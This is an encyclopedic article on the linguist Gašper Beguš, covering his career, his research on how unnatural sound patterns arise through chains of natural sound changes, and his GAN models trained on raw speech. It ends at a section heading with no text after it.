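# Gašper Beguš: career and research in linguistics, artificial intelligence and whale communication

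## Career and positions: from Slovenia to Harvard, Washington and Berkeley

Gašper Beguš is a Slovenian linguist and an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he runs a laboratory that studies language in people, animals and computer models. He is also the linguistics lead of Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, whose members record sperm whales and try to understand how they communicate. His specialty is phonology, the study of how a language organises its sounds. English, for instance, allows the sequence *mp* at the end of a word (*lamp*) but never at the beginning, and speakers follow this rule without being taught it.

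Before he worked on whales and computers, Beguš was a historical Indo-Europeanist, as he told Worthington and Alcantara in *Talking to Whales with Gašper Beguš*, an episode of a podcast from Berkeley's alumni magazine. The Indo-European family includes most of the languages of Europe and many of those of Iran and northern India, and Indo-European linguistics traces how they developed from a single ancestor. Nobody wrote that ancestor down, so linguists reconstruct it by comparing its descendants. For example, Latin has *pater* where English has *father*. One such match could be chance, but Latin *piscis* and *pes* also correspond to English *fish* and *foot*, and a whole series of matches between *p* and *f* is unlikely to be a coincidence. Linguists usually conclude that the ancestor had a *p* and that it became *f* in the Germanic branch, to which English belongs. Beguš described the work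 as reverse engineering, in which one learns as many dead languages as possible and works back to the sound of the language from which Latin, Greek, Sanskrit, Hittite and Tocharian descend.

### Ancient languages

Beguš studied Hittite, Sanskrit, Old Irish and Old Persian as an undergraduate, as he recalled in an interview with Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation (*Breaking the Wall of Hidden Whale Vowels*, 2026). All four are Indo-European languages, but their surviving texts differ greatly. Hittite survives on clay tablets from Bronze Age Anatolia, and Old Persian mostly in royal inscriptions. Sanskrit has a vast literature, while the earliest Irish manuscripts preserve the language largely as notes between the lines of Latin texts. Students of these languages can spend hours on a single sentence.

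In the same interview, Beguš said this training taught him to be patient with data and to notice exceptions. He thinks a historian of English can learn more from the plural *oxen* than from *books*, for example. Speakers can form a regular plural like *books* for any new noun, so it reveals little about the language's past. *Oxen* keeps an ending that many English nouns once had and almost all have lost. He thinks his habit of looking at exceptions gave him an edge at a time when most people who work with large datasets look for the overall trend.

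He also said that old texts had made him curious about distant minds. Whoever wrote the Hittite laws some 3,500 years ago had beliefs and fears unlike a modern reader's, but after enough hours with the text the reader begins to recognise the person. Beguš connects this directly to whales, which have never seen a tree or walked on a path, but which look after one another's calves and live in societies where grandmothers are important.

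He gave this account long afterward, as a finalist for a science prize, and people often make their careers seem more orderly in hindsight. The part about distant minds is harder to check, but the part about data and exceptions has some independent support. His Harvard dissertation is about rare and exceptional sound patterns, and some of its evidence comes from Avestan, Sogdian and Yaghnobi, which belong to the same Iranian branch of Indo-European as Old Persian.

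Beguš has kept up a tie with linguistics in Slovenia as a member of the editorial board of *Slovenski jezik • Slovene Linguistic Studies* (2025), whose two editors work at the Fran Ramovš Institute of the Slovenian Language and at Brigham Young University in Utah. He has also used Slovenian to explain whale sounds. He told Falling Walls that some Slovenian tones occur only on certain vowels, and compared this to a restriction he sees in the whales' clicks.

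### Harvard

Beguš received his doctorate in linguistics from Harvard in May 2018. In his dissertation, *Unnatural Phonology* (2018), written under the phonologist Kevin Ryan, he argues that sound patterns that run against the natural tendencies of speech arise through a series of sound changes, each natural by itself. Harvard's Department of Linguistics, Mind Brain Behavior Interfaculty Initiative and Committee on Australian Studies helped fund the research.

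Beguš's 2018 dissertation already shows him moving away from written sources. Historical linguists can only infer how Hittite was pronounced, from spellings and from related languages. For Tarma Quechua, a language of Peru, the linguist Willem Adelaar let Beguš analyse his recordings. Beguš examined the consonants in spectrograms, which plot the frequencies in a sound against time. Frequency analysis later became central to his work on whales. The Quechua material grew out of a manuscript he wrote with Aleksei Nazarov as second author, and it draws on Nazarov's 2008 study of the language. The dissertation also contains a learning experiment with human volunteers and an appendix on the computer functions Beguš wrote for his statistics.

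A 2017 paper on ejective stops was part of the same move towards measuring speech. Speakers make these consonants by closing the vocal folds, compressing the air above them and releasing it with a sharp pop. Many languages of the Caucasus have them, including Georgian. Ejectives are a natural interest for a linguist with his background, because some scholars have proposed that the ancestor of the Indo-European languages had them. Nobody can record its speakers to test that proposal, but linguists can measure ejectives in living languages. On his former homepage, Beguš lists Caucasian and Austronesian languages, along with Indo-European ones, among those whose sound systems he has worked and published on. The Austronesian family stretches from Madagascar across Indonesia to the Pacific.

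He also taught undergraduates. The Org, a website that collects staff profiles, lists him as a resident tutor and a coordinator of advising for second-year students. Resident tutors live among the undergraduates in one of Harvard's houses. His was probably Mather House, since he thanks its students, tutors and residents in his dissertation.

### Washington and Berkeley

After Harvard, Beguš became an assistant professor, an entry-level faculty position, at the University of Washington. His former homepage and his profile on Underline, a site that hosts recorded conference talks, both list this title. He then moved to the Department of Linguistics at Berkeley, again as an assistant professor.

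Beguš moved to Berkeley sometime between May 2018, when he finished at Harvard, and September 2023, when the programmers' website Stack Overflow interviewed him as the head of a Berkeley laboratory. He set up the laboratory before his promotion to associate professor, the rank that normally brings tenure. The biography accompanying his talk *Modeling language from raw speech in an unsupervised manner*, for the podcast series Lanfrica Talks, describes him as an assistant professor who directs the laboratory. He was an associate professor by 2026.

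The laboratory began as the Berkeley Speech and Computation Lab, and its main tool was the neural network, a computer model in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. The model learns as training strengthens some connections between units and weakens others. In *Gašper Beguš on Why Language Doesn’t Make Humans Special*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Beguš called such models "a rough mathematical approximation of how neurons work". But he had pointed out earlier that they need far more data than a child does.

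Beguš trains neural networks on raw audio rather than the text that chatbots learn from, because infants learn to speak years before they can read. Using audio also lets him check what a network has learned against well over a century of detailed research on speech sounds. On his old homepage, Beguš says he uses well-understood regularities of speech to interpret what goes on inside the network. He combines the models with brain imaging and with experiments on human listeners and speakers.

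The laboratory has since changed its name to the Berkeley Biological and Artificial Language Lab. Stack Overflow's *Computers are learning to read our minds* uses the earlier name, the Speech and Computation Lab, in September 2023, and the new name appears on the Bluesky profile where Beguš posted about his work in 2025 and 2026, so the change falls somewhere in between. His profile on the website of UBC Language Sciences, a research group at the University of British Columbia, still lists him as director of the lab under its old name.

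The new name suits the laboratory's work, which had expanded beyond speech and computation to include whales. In the 2026 interview with Falling Walls, Beguš said that he wanted to stop asking whether animals have language and instead ask which of its building blocks appear in humans, other animals and artificial systems. He expects linguistics to give equal weight to evidence from all three in the coming decades. That is ambitious for a field that, as he told Worthington and Alcantara, does not have a great history with animals. He said that linguists long thought of animals as either performing tricks or having nothing remotely like human language.

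### From a parrot to whales

Beguš told Mounk that before working on whales, he began his animal research with Irene Pepperberg, the psychologist who taught English words to a grey parrot named Alex. When shown a plate of green balls and blue squares, Alex could say how many green balls there were, which required him to attend to both colour and shape and then count. Beguš also likes the story of Alex's word for an apple, something like "banerry". He says that parrots find *p* hard to pronounce, and that Alex combined "banana" and "cherry" because an apple tastes like one and looks like the other. The word could also have been a slip that happened to please the people in the room, and a single coinage cannot settle which explanation is right. Beguš has recordings of Alex and studies them, partly for their phonetics, because parrots copy human speech far better than humans copy parrots.

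Beguš points out that Alex the parrot was much easier to study in one way, because he spoke a human language and the researchers knew what the words meant. Researchers studying a wild animal do not know which differences between its calls matter, or whether any do. Beguš's earlier training helps with this problem only up to a point. Hittite was unreadable until the First World War, when Bedřich Hrozný recognised that it was Indo-European and could use its similarities to languages he knew to interpret it. Sperm whale clicks have no known relatives that researchers could use in the same way.

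At Project CETI, Beguš leads the linguistic side of the effort to understand whale communication, using his neural networks as one source of hints about where to look. He also holds a post at Berkeley, where he is a member of the Institute of Cognitive and Brain Sciences and College Principal of Bowles Hall, a residential college for undergraduates. His role at Bowles Hall resembles in some ways the tutoring he did at Harvard.

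### Recognition and the Falling Walls competition

Beguš's recent audiences have come from well outside linguistics. On his Bluesky page, he reports giving a talk at OpenAI on how looking inside AI models can lead to scientific discoveries, and another at Berkeley's law school. IC2S2, the main international conference on computational social science, invited him to give a keynote in 2026. His Bluesky page also includes a more playful project, FinneGAN, a network that generates speech based on the text of James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. The book is full of words Joyce made up, and Beguš has said he was surprised by the inventiveness of his own networks, which produce English words that were not in their training data.

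In 2026 he was one of ten finalists in Social Sciences and Humanities for the Falling Walls Science Breakthroughs of the Year (Falling Walls, 2026). The foundation has held a science summit in Berlin every year since 2009, two decades after the fall of the Wall. Each entry names a "wall" that the research is supposed to break, and his was the wall of hidden whale vowels. Two of the other finalists in the category also dealt with language and machines: a project from the University of Namur to have AI learn language through interaction instead of text prediction alone, and a set of studies from Oxford on how AI systems change people's political beliefs.

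Jessica Jewell of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden won the award in Beguš's category. She studies how fast countries can change their energy systems, given political and social factors. The competition as a whole drew around 2,000 submissions, nominated by 474 institutions, according to Chalmers' *Research on the political feasibility of energy transitions receives international recognition* (2026).

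## Research at Harvard: how languages come to have unnatural sound patterns

In Greek, *ton topo* ("the place") is pronounced *tondopo* because *t* becomes *d* after *n*. In *Distinguishing Cognitive from Historical Influences in Phonology*, a 2022 article in the journal *Language*, Beguš reports that about 28 of 629 languages in one survey have a rule of this kind. The opposite rule, which turns *d* into *t* after *n*, is active in only two or three of about 600 languages. In his dissertation, he asks why some sound patterns are so much rarer than others.

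Linguists have two main explanations for why some sound patterns are more common than others. One, analytic bias, is that some patterns are harder to learn, so fewer languages keep them. The other, channel bias, is historical. Sound patterns come from sound changes, which are changes over time in how a language pronounces a sound, and some sound changes are more likely than others.

The Greek rule has an obvious physical cause. To say *n*, a speaker lowers the soft palate so that air escapes through the nose, then raises it for the next consonant. While it rises, a little air still leaks out and the space inside the mouth grows, and both effects help the vocal folds keep vibrating. This vibration, called voicing, distinguishes *d* from *t*. A *t* after *n* therefore tends to sound slightly like a *d*, and over generations this tendency can become a rule.

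The two answers usually predict the same thing. If volunteers in a laboratory struggle to learn a rare pattern, it may be rare because it is hard to learn, but history might have made it rare anyway. Beguš calls this the duplication problem. He gets around it by finding patterns for which the two answers predict different things, and to do that he needed a stricter definition of "unnatural".

### Natural, unmotivated and unnatural patterns

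Beguš starts from what he calls universal phonetic tendencies, which are pressures from speaking or hearing that act automatically in many languages and often become rules. They act even where no rule exists. English, for example, has no rule that turns *p* into *b*, but its speakers put more voicing into the *p* in an invented word like *tampa* than in one like *tarpa*.

A natural pattern follows such a tendency. An unmotivated pattern neither follows nor opposes one. In Eastern Ojibwe, for example, *n* becomes *sh* before certain vowels, but nothing about how people speak or hear favours either this change or its reverse in that position. An unnatural pattern goes against a universal tendency, as when post-nasal devoicing turns *d* into *t* after *n*.

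By this definition, many patterns that earlier linguists called unnatural are only unmotivated. Whether a pattern is natural also depends on where in the word it occurs. Losing the voicing of a *d* is natural at the end of a word, where voicing is hard to maintain, but unnatural between two vowels, where voicing is easy.

### How three natural changes can look like one unnatural change

Suppose a language has the words *anda* and *ada* and goes through three sound changes. The letter *ð* stands for the first sound of English *this*.

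| Sound change | After a nasal | Between vowels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | anda | ada |
| 1. *d* becomes *ð*, except after a nasal | anda | aða |
| 2. Every remaining *d* becomes *t* | anta | aða |
| 3. *ð* becomes *d* | anta | ada |

No sound change turned *d* into *t* only after *n*, although comparing just the first and last rows suggests that one did. Beguš calls such a sequence of changes the Blurring Process, because the last change blurs the evidence of the first.

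Each step has a physical explanation. A stop such as *d* blocks the air completely, while a fricative such as *ð* lets it through a narrow gap. Between vowels, speakers often don't close the gap fully. Spanish is at this stage today, with a *ð* in *nada* and a *d* in *anda*. The third change is natural because fricatives require more precision than stops, and if the tongue overshoots the gap, it produces a stop.

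The second change is harder to defend, since it removes voicing in the position where voicing is easiest. Beguš answers that it affects every *d* in the language, and the only ones left happen to follow nasals. Closing the mouth makes voicing harder in every position, because air pressure builds up behind the closure until the vocal folds stop vibrating, and a preceding nasal only weakens this effect. In one sample of 272 English voiced stops after nasals, voicing stopped before the end of the closure in 22% of cases. In a separate survey of 706 languages, 166 have only voiceless stops and four have only voiced ones.

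He also argues that an unnatural alternation needs at least three changes. In his proof, he assumes that a sound change never runs against a universal tendency and that it alters only one feature of a sound at a time. *D* and *t* differ only in voicing, so the first assumption rules out a direct step from *d* to *t* after *n*. Some other feature has to change first, such as whether the sound is a stop or a fricative. A second change can then remove the voicing. But the consonants in the two forms, *aða* and *anta*, now differ in two features, so a third change has to turn the fricative back into a stop. By the same reasoning, an unmotivated alternation needs at least two changes.

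The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is the one-feature rule, which Beguš treats as at least a strong tendency, citing a study of Turkic languages in which 79% of consonant changes altered a single feature. He also limits the claim to alternations, where the same piece of a word appears in two forms, because a gap, such as a language with no *t* at the ends of words, can arise in fewer steps. The second assumption, that unnatural sound changes do not happen, is more controversial because some linguists think they do. To answer them, he needs evidence that the intermediate stages existed.

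### Evidence from Yaghnobi, Tswana and other languages

The best evidence comes from Yaghnobi, a language spoken by about 13,500 people in Tajikistan. It descends from Sogdian, which has written records from the first millennium. The still older Avestan is close to Sogdian's ancestor, so the texts show successive stages of the sound changes. Beguš compares the word for "ten", which is *dasa* in Avestan, *ðasa* in Sogdian and *das* in Yaghnobi, with a word for "tie", which changed from *band* to *vant*. The *d* of "ten" became a fricative and then a stop again, while the *d* of "tie" stayed a stop but lost its voicing, becoming *t*.

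Yaghnobi also provides evidence for the doubtful second step. Sogdian kept *d* in one other position, after voiced fricatives such as *z*, and there too it became *t*, as in Sogdian *pəzda* ("smoke"), which corresponds to Yaghnobi *past*. We would expect this if the language devoiced all its remaining stops, but it would be an odd coincidence if the change were specific to nasals. Yaghnobi is an imperfect example, however, because only *ð* went through the third change, and speakers have since borrowed words with *nd* from Tajik, so the rule is no longer active.

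In Tswana, a language of southern Africa, different speakers still show the separate steps. Some pronounce an old *b* as *p* everywhere. Others turn it into a fricative except after *m*. A third group has *p* after *m* and *b* elsewhere, as if both changes had happened in their speech and the fricatives had then become stops again. Patrick Dickens proposed this history for Tswana in 1984, and Larry Hyman developed it in 2001. Beguš collected the other cases and argued that they have the same history.

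In *Post-nasal devoicing and the blurring process* (2018), published in the 2019 volume of the *Journal of Linguistics*, Beguš counts thirteen cases of post-nasal devoicing across eight language families, or nine cases on a stricter count, since several of the languages are closely related. Sicilian has a version with a different consonant. The *j* sound (as in English *jam*) in standard Italian *angelo* corresponds to a *ch* sound in Sicilian, but elsewhere the same Italian consonant corresponds to a *y* sound. This suggests that the consonant had already softened everywhere except after *n* when devoicing occurred. In Konyagi, a language of Senegal, the old voiced stops never went through the third change, and neighbouring Basari still largely preserves the first stage.

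### Robert Blust and the case for a single step

Robert Blust, a specialist in the Austronesian languages of South-East Asia and the Pacific, argued in 2005 that unnatural sound changes occur in a single step. His examples included Buginese, spoken on Sulawesi, and Murik, spoken on Borneo. One explanation he considered was hypercorrection, in which speakers heard a *d* after *n*, assumed the nasal had voiced it, and "restored" a *t* that had never been there.

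Beguš objects that if speakers could undo any natural tendency in this way, every unnatural change should be possible. He also finds traces of the first stage in both languages. In Buginese, an older *bumbun* ("heap up") became *wumpun*, so *b* had weakened to *w* except after a nasal. He concedes that with only the Austronesian cases, linguists would probably have had to accept a single change, because these languages have no written record or dialects that show the stages. His argument for those languages depends on analogy with Yaghnobi and Tswana.

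Blust had a stronger example in Berawan, a group of dialects on Borneo in which voiced stops lost their voicing between vowels. He insisted that only one feature had changed, which would rule out a chain of natural steps. But an old *b* between vowels became *k* in Berawan, not *p*. As Beguš points out, the sound must have moved from the lips to the back of the mouth before it lost its voicing, or original *p* would have become *k* as well. He proposes that the voiced stops became fricatives, lost their voicing and then became stops again. This explanation removes one of the clearest examples of a one-step unnatural change, though it does not prove that such changes are impossible.

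### Tarma Quechua

Unnatural patterns can also be tendencies rather than strict rules. Most Quechua dialects have only voiceless stops in their native words, but in the Tarma dialect many cases of *p* and *k* have become *b* and *g*. In *Gradient trends against phonetic naturalness*, Beguš and Nazarov counted these consonants in a published vocabulary. After nasals, where voicing is easiest, only 7 of 74 are voiced. Between vowels, 99 of 233 are voiced, and after voiceless consonants, where voicing should be hardest, 68 of 79 are. Adelaar's 1970 recordings of one speaker confirm that clusters such as the *kb* of *takba* begin without voicing and end with it.

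Some evidence suggests that this pattern is more than a leftover of history. Some suffixes begin with *p* after nasals and with *b* elsewhere. Speakers also changed a few Spanish loans to fit it, including *vaca* ("cow"), which became *waaga*. Beguš and Nazarov emphasize *taruka* ("deer"), from Spanish *taruga*, because the dialect's own sound changes never turned *g* into *k*. That example is weak because Spanish had borrowed the word from Quechua. Their other example, a word for "thank you" from Spanish *dios se lo pague* in which *k* replaces the Spanish *g*, does not have this problem. They call for tests with invented words before anyone draws firm conclusions.

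The pattern matters for theories of what speakers know. Many of these theories describe a grammar as a set of weighted constraints, such as "avoid voiced stops at the end of a word", which compete with a pressure to leave words as they are. Suppose that every constraint is natural. If the pressure to leave words alone is overwhelming, natural and unnatural forms come out equally often, and if it is any weaker, the natural form wins more often. Whatever the weights,

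$$P(\text{natural}) \geq P(\text{unnatural})$$

Tarma Quechua violates this inequality. A theory could allow unnatural constraints too, but it would no longer explain why unnatural patterns are rare. In his dissertation, Beguš proposes allowing them and adding a separate weight for how likely each pattern is to arise historically.

### Estimating how often history produces a pattern

To calculate this likelihood, Beguš uses a survey of consonant changes that Martin Kümmel published in 2007. For a single sound change *S*, the historical probability is a simple proportion:

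$$P(S)=\frac{\text{number of languages with } S}{\text{number of languages surveyed}}$$

For a pattern *A* that needs a chain of *n* changes, he multiplies the separate probabilities and divides by the number of orders in which the changes could occur, since only one order gives the right result:

$$P(A)=\frac{P(S_1)\times P(S_2)\times\cdots\times P(S_n)}{n!}$$

In the survey, the first of the three changes behind post-nasal devoicing appears in 47 of 294 languages, the second in 15 of 263 and the third in 17 of 216. Multiplying these proportions and dividing by six gives about 0.01%, or one language in ten thousand.

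He finds the margin of error by bootstrapping. A computer draws languages at random from the survey, putting each one back before the next draw, to build many new samples of the same size. It recalculates the probability for each sample, and the spread of the results gives a 95% interval of 0.006% to 0.02%. This interval accounts for chance in which languages were sampled, but not for whether the survey represents the world's languages. The formula also assumes that the changes are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely.

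Beguš used the calculation to find a case where history and ease of learning predict different outcomes. After the second change, the language has *aða* beside *anta*, and speakers have to learn an alternation in two features. After the third, it has *ada* beside *anta*, which differ in only one. If history alone mattered, the two-feature pattern should be about fifty times more common, because it needs one change fewer. If ease of learning also mattered, the simpler pattern should be more common than that ratio predicts, even though it is unnatural. By his count, three to six languages have the two-feature pattern, and two or three have active post-nasal devoicing. These numbers are tiny, and two of the languages in the second group, Tswana and Shekgalagari, are close relatives, but the ratio is far below fifty to one.

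### The case for learning biases

Many experiments support at least one kind of learning bias. Volunteers consistently find rules harder to learn when they involve more features. The evidence that unnatural rules are also harder to learn is mixed. A few studies found that they are, but several others found no difference.

The linguist Paul Kiparsky made the stronger claim that something in the human mind must exclude a rule that voices consonants at the end of words. He pointed out that several sequences of sound changes could produce such a rule, yet no language seems to have one. Beguš agrees that there is no secure example. Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, comes close, but its rule applies only to words of one syllable, and the resulting consonants remain measurably different from ordinary voiced ones. But on his account, a pattern that needs three changes in the right order could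 be missing just because it is so improbable.

He also points to Tswana, where a sequence of sound changes produced an unnatural rule. Kiparsky's theory implies that the mind should have blocked the last change. Andries Coetzee and Rigardt Pretorius found that Tswana speakers even apply the rule to invented words. People can evidently learn an unnatural rule, although this does not show that they learn it as easily as a natural one. To argue that they do, Beguš relies on experiments that tested the specific patterns in his dissertation and found no difference in how easily people learned them. He thinks researchers should test each pair of patterns separately rather than extend a result from one pair to all of phonology.

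### The Martian experiment

The dissertation's learning experiment addresses this disagreement, and the article in *Language* reports it for speakers of English and Slovenian. Beguš taught volunteers words of an invented language, "Martian", with pictures of Martian creatures. They learned to form plurals with a prefix, *on-* or *en-*, which became *om-* or *em-* before consonants made with the lips. The instructions drew attention to the choice of vowel, but the experiment tested the consonants, which nobody mentioned. Some words followed the simple but unnatural pattern, as in singular *balu* and plural *ompalu*. An equal number followed the more complex pattern, as in singular *vona* and plural *ompona*.

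The volunteers then heard new plurals, such as *ompara*, and chose between two singulars, *bara* and *vara*. Since the training supported both equally, any preference would have to come from the volunteers. In total, 353 people took part, 203 online in English and 150 in person in Slovenia. He excluded some, mainly because they had studied linguistics or did not finish, and analysed the answers of the remaining 280.

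With *b* and *v*, English speakers chose the simple pattern 57.6% of the time and Slovenian speakers 60.3%. With *d* and *z*, neither group had a clear preference. The effect is small, and in English it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). In one version of the analysis, the interval for English includes the possibility of no effect. The evidence for Slovenian is stronger (p = 0.005).

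Adults' native language can influence their choices in such a task, a problem that does not arise with the untrained neural networks Beguš later studied. He therefore tested speakers of two languages, English and Slovenian. Slovenian uses *v* more often than *b*, so if people had chosen the more familiar sound, Slovenian speakers should have preferred *v*. They preferred *b*, slightly more strongly than English speakers did.

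It is less clear that the preference involves learning. Neither answer was wrong, so the volunteers could have chosen *b* without learning either rule, perhaps because *b* sounds more like *p* than *v* does. Beguš acknowledges this and counts such a preference as cognitive too. That is reasonable, but it makes the result weaker evidence for analytic bias in the strict sense that some patterns are harder to learn.

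### Catalysis

Beguš suggests that a slight mental preference, like that found in the laboratory, can speed up a sound change that a physical tendency has started, though the preference does not change a language by itself. He calls this mechanism catalysis. For example, speakers who have *aða* beside *anta* may occasionally close the gap in *ð* too far and say *ada*. Most such slips disappear, but if listeners find *ada* easier to connect with *anta*, they will pick it up a little more readily, and over generations it can become the normal pronunciation. This could happen among adults as well as children, which is an advantage over theories that attribute all change to first-language learners.

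Historical evidence gives this some support. Beguš finds that at least some voiced fricatives became stops in 44 of 216 languages overall, but in 6 of 10 where the change would simplify an alternation. The difference is statistically significant, though ten languages is a very small sample. It also means that the changes in the chain are not fully independent, so his formula probably underestimates how often post-nasal devoicing should arise.

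Beguš therefore uses each bias to explain a different fact, attributing the rarity of unnatural patterns mainly to history and the avoidance of complex ones mainly to the mind. However, a 2021 study by Youngah Do and Jonathan Havenhill found limited evidence that volunteers who practised saying the words aloud gave more natural answers, which suggests that naturalness can affect learning. Beguš replies that this result reflects the effort of pronunciation, which also drives sound change, and so belongs with channel bias. But if pronunciation shapes what people learn, the distinction between the two biases depends partly on how one defines learning.

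## Research with artificial networks: speech models and tests of language models

One reason Beguš gives for training artificial neural networks on recordings of speech is that they have no mouth and, before training, no language. The volunteers who learned Martian already had a native language and a human mouth, and either could have influenced their choices. If a network learns a sound pattern, then learning that pattern requires neither a mouth nor a prior language.

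### How a network learns from recordings

Beguš uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It has two networks: a Generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a sound, and a Discriminator, which receives these sounds along with real recordings. Training makes the Discriminator better at telling them apart and adjusts the Generator so that the Discriminator makes more mistakes. The Generator's output is noise at first but resembles speech after thousands of rounds.

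In the audio version that Beguš uses, the Generator starts from 100 numbers between −1 and 1, called latent variables, and produces about one second of sound. The Discriminator gives every sound a score, *D*, for how real it seems. Training pushes the following quantity in opposite directions for the two networks:

$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

Here *x* is a real recording, *z* is a list of latent variables and *G(z)* is the sound the Generator makes from *z*. The first term is the average score of the real recordings and the second is the average score of the generated sounds. The Discriminator learns to widen the gap between these averages, and the Generator learns to narrow it.

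In *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (2020), Beguš proposed GANs as a model of how children learn speech. Most earlier computer models of phonology started from symbols such as *p* and *s*, as if the child had already divided the stream of sound into units. A GAN starts from the sound waves of unlabeled recordings. The Generator has no direct access to these recordings, so it can't copy them. Beguš compares the Discriminator's role to the pressure on children to imitate the people around them.

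### English stops after *s*

English speakers release a puff of air after the *p* of *pit* but not after the *p* of *spit*, and they treat *t* and *k* the same way. Phoneticians call the puff aspiration and measure it as the delay between the release of the consonant and the start of voicing. Children have to learn this difference, which isn't automatic.

To test whether a GAN could learn it too, Beguš took 5,463 short pieces of speech from TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 630 American speakers. Each piece came from the beginning of a word and contained *p*, *t* or *k* and a vowel, and 533 had an *s* in front. In these recordings the delay for *p* averaged 50 milliseconds without *s* and 19 with it. A brief silence separates the *s* from the aspiration, so the network had to connect two parts of the sound that are not adjacent.

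Beguš measured 314 of the trained Generator's sounds. Aspiration was significantly shorter after *s*, but the average difference was only 23 milliseconds, compared with 32 in the recordings. In 19 of the 156 sounds with *s*, aspiration lasted longer than it did after *s* in any of the recordings.

Beguš points out that children make similar mistakes. In a 1980 study by Bond and Wilson, children who could already pronounce *s* before a stop usually shortened the aspiration there, but occasionally made it very long. The network's mistakes have a simpler explanation, however, since nine in ten of its training examples had no *s*, and one would expect a partly trained network to produce too much aspiration. Beguš also stopped the training at the first point where he could measure the sounds reliably, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Tracking the errors as training continues would allow a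 better comparison with children, but he left that for later work.

### What the latent variables control

Beguš also wanted to know how the network represents an *s*. He examined 3,800 generated sounds, found an *s* in 271 of them, and used logistic regression to estimate how each latent variable affected the probability *p* of an *s*. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1z_1+\cdots+\beta_{100}z_{100}$$

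A large coefficient *β*, positive or negative, means that the variable has a strong relation to *s*. Seven variables stood out.

This was only a correlation, so he changed the variables and generated new sounds. When he set all seven to the edge of their training range, 73 of 100 sounds contained an *s* or something close to it, up from about 7%. When he then set a single variable to −25, far outside that range, 96 of 100 sounds had an *s*. When he gradually moved a variable in the other direction, the hiss became quieter until it disappeared, and aspiration took its place.

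The seven variables also affect the quality of the hiss in different ways. Beguš compares them to the features phonologists use to describe sounds, such as voicing, but acknowledges that the match is imperfect. Phonologists usually treat a feature as either present or absent, whereas these variables change the sound gradually. The cutoff at seven was also partly a matter of judgement.

*A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (2025) reports that Chen and Elsner found a similar effect, with two latent variables that together control how nasal a vowel sounds. The paper also describes an experiment in which Beguš trained a network on reduplication, the repetition of part of a word. By changing the variables for reduplication and for a particular sound together, he got the network to reduplicate a sound that had appeared in its training data only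 without reduplication. This is better evidence for something like a rule than the aspiration result, because the network had no such example to copy.

### Networks that must convey information

Children learn words as well as sounds. In *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, Beguš (2020) added a third network to model this. The Generator receives a code along with its random numbers, and training adjusts both the Generator and the third network so that the third network can more easily recover the code from the sound alone. The code could come to represent anything, including the speaker's voice, but words are usually the easiest to tell apart, so each code tends to become associated with a word.

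In ciwGAN, each word has its own position in the code. In fiwGAN, every position can be on or off independently, so *n* positions can represent 2ⁿ words, and one position can stand for a property that several words share.

Beguš trained a ciwGAN on 3,205 recordings of *oily*, *rag*, *suit*, *water* and *year*. One code produced *rag* 98 times out of 100. The code he assigned to *oily* produced *oily* only 26 times and *water* 61 times, though *oily* became more common with further training.

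A fiwGAN that learned eight words, including *suit* and *dark*, also produced *start*, although its training data contained no *st* sequences. Beguš interprets it as *dark* with an *s* added, because the code for *dark* has the same value in its first position as the codes for *ask*, *greasy* and *suit*. He calculates an 8.6% chance that such a match would arise at random, so the evidence that this position represents *s* is weak. An English speaker may also hear a real word in an unclear sound, but the spectrogram shows the hiss, silence and burst of a real *st*.

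The method worked less well with all 6,229 different words in TIMIT. Beguš checked 70 of the 8,192 possible codes, and 29 of them each produced mostly one recognisable word. He had also cut the recordings into words beforehand, whereas children have to find the words in continuous speech themselves.

These designs fit a broader idea about language, "informative imitation", that Beguš described to Mounk. A child imitates its parents, and its sounds must carry information that the parents can decode. In a ciwGAN, the Discriminator enforces imitation, while the third network makes the sounds informative. *Basic syntax from speech* (2023) reports that networks of this family also join words spontaneously. Beguš has trained the same kind of network on sperm whale clicks.

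### Comparison with the brainstem

A network could produce speech-like sounds while processing them very differently from a brain. Beguš, Alan Zhou (Johns Hopkins University) and T. Christina Zhao (University of Washington) therefore compared activity inside the networks with electrical activity in the human brainstem, which processes sound before it reaches the cortex (*Encoding of speech in convolutional layers and the brain stem*, 2023). Zhao had recorded the brain responses for an earlier study with Patricia Kuhl.

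In that study, 14 English speakers and 15 Spanish speakers listened to thousands of repetitions of one artificial syllable. English speakers hear it as *ba* and Spanish speakers as *pa*, because the boundary between *b* and *p* differs between the two languages. One peak in the brainstem response, which corresponds to the start of voicing, came later in the Spanish speakers.

Beguš and colleagues trained two GANs on English syllables and two on Mexican Spanish syllables, then gave the Discriminators the same artificial syllable. They averaged the activity of all the units in the first layer at each moment, much as a scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. After alignment and rescaling, the correlation between the network and brain signals was 0.74 for English and 0.77 for Spanish, where 1 is a perfect match.

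Some similarity is expected because both signals follow the same sound wave, and the authors warn that correlations can appear even in untrained networks. The timing is more informative, because at a few points in the syllable the Spanish networks peaked later than the English ones, as the Spanish speakers' brainstems had. The Generators showed the same difference. But there were only two GANs for each language, and the English and Spanish recordings came from different collections, so something other than language could have contributed.

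*Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* supports the general approach with other speech networks. In that study, the networks' successive layers corresponded to successive stages of the path from the ear to the cortex.

### Mandarin tones

In Mandarin, a syllable's meaning can depend on whether its pitch is high, rising, low or falling. In *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, Schenck and Beguš (2025) tested whether a ciwGAN with four codes would discover these four tones. They trained one model on recordings of three men, one on three women and one on all six speakers.

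Only the men's model learned four fairly distinct tones. Its codes accounted for 12% of the variation in pitch, compared with 27% for the actual tones in the real recordings. The codes in the other two models accounted for about 2%. Schenck and Beguš could not explain why the women's recordings were harder to learn from, even though their wider pitch range should have helped.

The model with all six speakers learned something like the high and falling tones, which are also the first that Chinese children pronounce correctly. Linguists usually say that children learn rising tones later because these are harder to produce, but that can't explain the result for a network, which has no mouth. The researchers suggest that the rising and low tones are easy to confuse, though this explanation rests on one partly successful model.

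### How closely a GAN resembles a child

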